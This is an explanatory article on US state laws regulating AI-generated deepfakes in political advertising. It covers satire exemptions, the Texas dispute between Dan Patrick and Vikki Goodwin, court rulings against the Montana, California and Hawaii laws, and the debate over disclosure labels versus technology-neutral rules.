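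The states have moved faster. In October, Flavin put the number of states with laws on AI in political media at 31, up from 20 in Stewart and Littau's review. Some ban certain deepfakes near an election, but FiftyPlusOne found that most only require a label on ads that show a candidate saying or doing something they didn't. Many of the rules begin 60 or 90 days before the vote, so they didn't apply to much of the primary season. Many also cover only media meant to harm a candidate, so a campaign can post flattering AI videos of its own candidate without a label.

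| Law | When it applies | What it restricts | Treatment of satire | Status after the election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2019 | Within 30 days of an election | Deepfake videos made to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | No separate exemption, but the maker must intend to deceive | In force |
| California, 2024 | From 120 days before an election to 60 days after | "Materially deceptive" election media | Exempt only if labeled | Struck down in August 2025 |
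| Montana, 2025 | Within 60 days of an election | Unlabeled AI content meant to injure a candidate's or party's reputation or deceive voters | Exempt | Blocked for two plaintiffs, in force for everyone else |

Enforcement has been rare. Michigan generally requires disclaimers on AI-generated political content, but Jackson reported in July that only one person had ever used the law, a state Senate candidate who sued over how they were portrayed. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican legislator who co-sponsored the law, credits it with keeping Michigan's AI videos exaggerated rather than believable. He may be right, but campaigns in states without such a law also made a lot of obvious parody.

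### How satire exemptions work

California's definition covered only media that would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record of what it shows. A cartoon doesn't meet that definition, so its maker needs no satire exemption. The exemption matters for something like the "dramatic reading" ad, which looks authentic but whose sponsor can call it a performance.

State legislatures have handled satire and parody differently. Montana exempted "a deepfake that constitutes satire or parody," as well as broadcasters that are paid to air a deepfake or required by federal law to run a candidate's ad. California let satirists post deceptive-looking videos only if they labeled them as manipulated. Texas has no specific exemption and relies on the idea that someone making an honest joke doesn't intend to deceive.

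All of these leave someone in government to decide whether a video is a joke, and sponsors have an obvious reason to say it is. Axios reported that New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican gubernatorial candidate's AI ad for allegedly lacking the required label, and that the candidate responded that the ad was satire. Flavin cites Purdue University researchers who found that most political deepfakes aren't meant to mislead, but that telling satire from deception has proved legally intractable.

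### Did Dan Patrick's video of Vikki Goodwin break Texas law?

The best test of the Texas law in 2026 came from the race for lieutenant governor. The campaign of Dan Patrick, the Republican incumbent, released two ads with AI-generated video of his opponent, Democratic state representative Vikki Goodwin. In the better-known ad, a convincing likeness of Goodwin stands in the crowd at a University of Texas football game and cheers, "Soda tax, brisket tax, happiness tax!" The shot then widens to show an oddly shaped field, according to Shuham.

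On September 19, Goodwin filed a complaint with the Travis County Sheriff's Office and attached a sworn affidavit. In it, she said the figure in the video looked like her but "was not actually me" (Leggio, 2026, *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*). Patrick's spokesperson, Allen Blakemore, called the material "an obvious parody produced to entertain" and said "no reasonable person could view it any other way". He also said the campaign had published none of it within 30 days of the election.

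Under the 2019 law, a person commits an offense by creating a deepfake video and causing someone to publish or distribute it within 30 days of an election. The video must appear to show a real person doing something that didn't happen. Its maker must intend to deceive, and must also intend to injure a candidate or influence the result. The offense is a misdemeanor punishable by up to a year in jail, so prosecutors would have to prove every part beyond reasonable doubt.

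Goodwin could easily show that the video depicts her doing something she never did, and Patrick could not plausibly deny wanting to influence the result, since every campaign ad is meant to do that. Her case was weakest on intent to deceive, which the law requires in addition to intent either to injure a candidate or to influence the result. Her affidavit accused him of "intent to deceive Texans, injure a candidate, or influence the result", which reads as though any one of these would be enough.

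The words of the cheer help Patrick because the ad-makers wrote them to get a laugh. Some American cities do tax soda, but no politician campaigns on a happiness tax, and cheering for a brisket tax would badly hurt a politician in Texas. The misshapen field helps him less, because it could be an AI error that the campaign never intended as a clue. A jury might decide that some viewers would believe the video, but doubt that Patrick's campaign meant them to.

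The dates were just as important. Patrick counted back 30 days from the election on November 3, so the restricted period began on October 4, when the posts had been gone for two weeks. Goodwin argued that the election effectively starts when people can vote. In-person early voting began on October 19, exactly 30 days after she filed her complaint, and officials were about to send out mail ballots. By her count, the posts were still public on the first day of the restricted period.

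Her reading makes sense as policy, because a correction comes too late for someone who has already voted. But courts generally read criminal laws narrowly when the wording is unclear, and "within 30 days of an election" probably means 30 days before election day. The campaign had also first posted the videos before the period began under either reading, so Goodwin would have had to persuade a court that leaving a post online counts as distributing it.

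The posts disappeared from Patrick's X account on September 20. Goodwin's communications director, Sophia Mirto, told Leggio that this "seems like an admission of guilt". The removal could equally have been ordinary caution, since a lawyer who thought the posts were legal in September might still want them gone before October 4. Goodwin then wrote to Elon Musk, who owns X, asking him to give the posts to law enforcement as "evidence of a crime". One of the posts survives on the Internet Archive.

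No one appears to have been charged, and no court seems to have ruled on the parody defense or the 30 days. The complaint may still have got Goodwin part of what she wanted, because the videos came down a month before early voting. It also brought the videos a lot of publicity, and national newspapers described the joke.

### Why a judge blocked Montana's law

In Montana, a political committee called Accountability in State Government used AI to add things like pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of legislative candidates, then sent out flyers with the altered pictures. Three candidates complained to Chris Gallus, the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, and his office began investigating. The committee and its treasurer, the former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, sued on May 6.

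Gallus then conceded the point. According to HLLI, the law firm that represented the committee, he declared that the flyers used "humorous or outlandish images" to criticize voting records and fell squarely within the satire exemption, and said he would dismiss the complaints. That was a generous reading, because a candidate beside a pride flag isn't outlandish, and a reader who didn't know the candidate could easily think the photograph was real. Another commissioner might have ruled against the committee.

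On September 16, Judge Susan Watters granted a preliminary injunction anyway. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a summary of the case by Pamela Chestek, reports that Watters did not think Gallus's promise ended the dispute. She found that the law restricted speech based on content and viewpoint, and that although protecting elections was a compelling interest, the law was not narrowly tailored to it. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) quotes the wording that creates the viewpoint problem. The law covers content made "with the intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party, so someone could use the same AI tools to flatter a candidate without a label.

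Watters also objected to the satire exemption itself, Flavin reported, because it forces officials to make subjective judgments about protected speech. Legislators add such exemptions to protect satirists, but an exemption helps a speaker only after an official agrees that it applies. In the case of the flyers, Bartel's committee first had to go through an investigation and hire lawyers. Vermont's Act 75 has the same exemption and a similar weakness.

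Watters found the law *likely* unconstitutional and blocked it only for the people who had sued, so Flavin was wrong to write that she "struck it down". She kept her order narrow, citing the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Trump v. CASA*, which limits judges' power to issue orders that protect everyone. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the order stops the commissioner and the attorney general from policing the AI ads of Bartel and his committee, leaving them free to run the ads they had planned for the general election. Any other Montana group that sent similar flyers in October still had to comply with the law.

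### California and Hawaii

A court struck down all of California's law, AB 2839. The bill was already before the legislature when Musk shared the fake Kamala Harris ad in the summer of 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom said the bill would make such a video illegal, according to *Kamala Harris, Satire, and Where the Wild Things Are*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The video's creator, Christopher Kohls, sued on September 17, 2024, the day Newsom signed the bill.

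In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Kohls argued that the law violated his free speech and was too vague to follow. In its opposition brief, the state compared the law to existing bans on knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm. It argued that it had compelling interests in protecting electoral integrity and preventing fraud, and that the exemption for labeled satire protected people like Kohls.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law two weeks later, largely because of the required label, which was so big that it would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. On August 29, 2025, he issued a final ruling for Kohls and the other plaintiffs, holding that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025), he also found that it both censored and compelled speech, and that the state had less restrictive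 ways to protect elections. A summary of *Kohls v. Bonta* in the Vermont legislature's files calls it a case of first impression, meaning no court had decided the question before. No appeals court appears to have reviewed the decision, so judges elsewhere can follow its reasoning but don't have to.

A federal court in Hawaii reached a similar result in January 2026. Hawaii's Act 191 prohibited distributing deceptive media "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or chances. The court objected that defamation and fraud typically require actual harm, whereas Act 191 required only a speculative risk of it (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Clay Calvert, in AEI's *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, accepts that Hawaii may have meant well but thinks its legislators gave too little weight to satirists who mock politicians.

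These rulings come from trial courts and concern laws with different flaws. A ban on AI calls that give voters the wrong election date would be far easier to defend, because it targets a specific, checkable lie that can keep someone from voting.

### The case for requiring disclosure

The best argument for disclosure is that it lets the ad run. A sponsor can still show a fake Ossoff or a fake Talarico, and only has to add a fact that it knows and viewers can't easily find out. Viewers also see the label with the ad, whereas a correction in the last days of a campaign may reach few of them. In *Citizens United* (2010), the decision that freed corporations and unions to spend on elections, eight of nine justices upheld a similar requirement that political ads name their sponsor.

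Public Citizen, an advocacy group that helped write the laws in Michigan and several other states, is mostly concerned about rare but serious cases. Ilana Beller of the group told Jackson she worries about a "nightmare scenario" in which an AI trick swings an election in one of the states without a law. Most of the 2026 ads were nothing like that, but legislators can reasonably prepare for a damaging fake before one appears, since they couldn't pass a law in the few days between its release and the vote.

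The free-speech objection to disclosure is stronger than it first seems. A notice that the events never happened can ruin a joke that depends on a straight face, whereas "Paid for by Collins for Senate" doesn't change what an ad means. In *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen*, the firm HLLI complains of "government-drafted disclaimers" and of vague standards that invite politically motivated enforcement. The worry about enforcement applies even if nobody acts in bad faith, because attorneys general and many election officials are elected or appointed by politicians, and a satirist has to spend time and money on a formal inquiry even if it ends in a dismissal.

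Legislators could fix some of these problems. Burniston proposes rules that focus on deepfakes and regulate the manner of speech without regard to its content. A law that required the same short notice on every realistic AI likeness of a candidate, flattering or hostile, would avoid the bias against criticism that Watters found in Montana. It would also apply to many harmless ads, including jokes, and a judge might still call it content-based because it singles out speech about candidates. A narrower law would restrict less speech, but officials would have to decide which ads are deceptive, so no wording avoids both problems. The broader law's effect would also depend on whether viewers notice labels, and many don't.

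### Brennen's alternative

Scott Babwah Brennen, whose own experiment gave him reasons to doubt labels, opposes laws that single out AI. If legislators are worried about fake deceptive content, he told Jackson, "it shouldn't matter if it's AI-generated or Photoshop-generated or an actor." He and Matt Perault had already reviewed the policy options in *The new political ad machine* (Brennen and Perault, 2024). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports the FEC on related grounds, arguing that it should regulate the harmful activity and not the tool. It adds that the commission lacks the expertise to write good rules for a technology that changes so quickly.

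The proposal fits the ads well. A law on synthetic media might cover the birthday-party ad against Sherrod Brown but not the same scene filmed with a lookalike, whereas a technology-neutral rule would treat them alike. It would also avoid arguments over how much AI an ad must contain before the law applies. And it would not restrict the many ads that use AI only for harmless content, such as a generated skyline.

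But a general ban on deceptive political ads wouldn't help with the hardest question, which is what counts as deception. It may make that question harder, because it would also cover selective quotations, misleading statistics and other long-standing campaign practices. Ohio had a law against false campaign statements in any medium, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2016. Judges would probably treat a new general ban the same way, given *Alvarez*. AI-specific laws at least apply to only a small part of political speech.

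A neutral rule is more likely to survive if it covers only invented quotations. The Supreme Court held in 1991 that a made-up quotation can support a libel claim if it materially changes the meaning of what the person said. That applies whether a journalist types the quotation or a voice generator speaks it. Under such a rule, Talarico's complaint about the "dramatic reading" would depend on the asides. A court could compare the script with his old posts, see that he never wrote "this one is touching", and decide whether adding it changed what viewers would think he meant, without having to decide whether the ad was funny.
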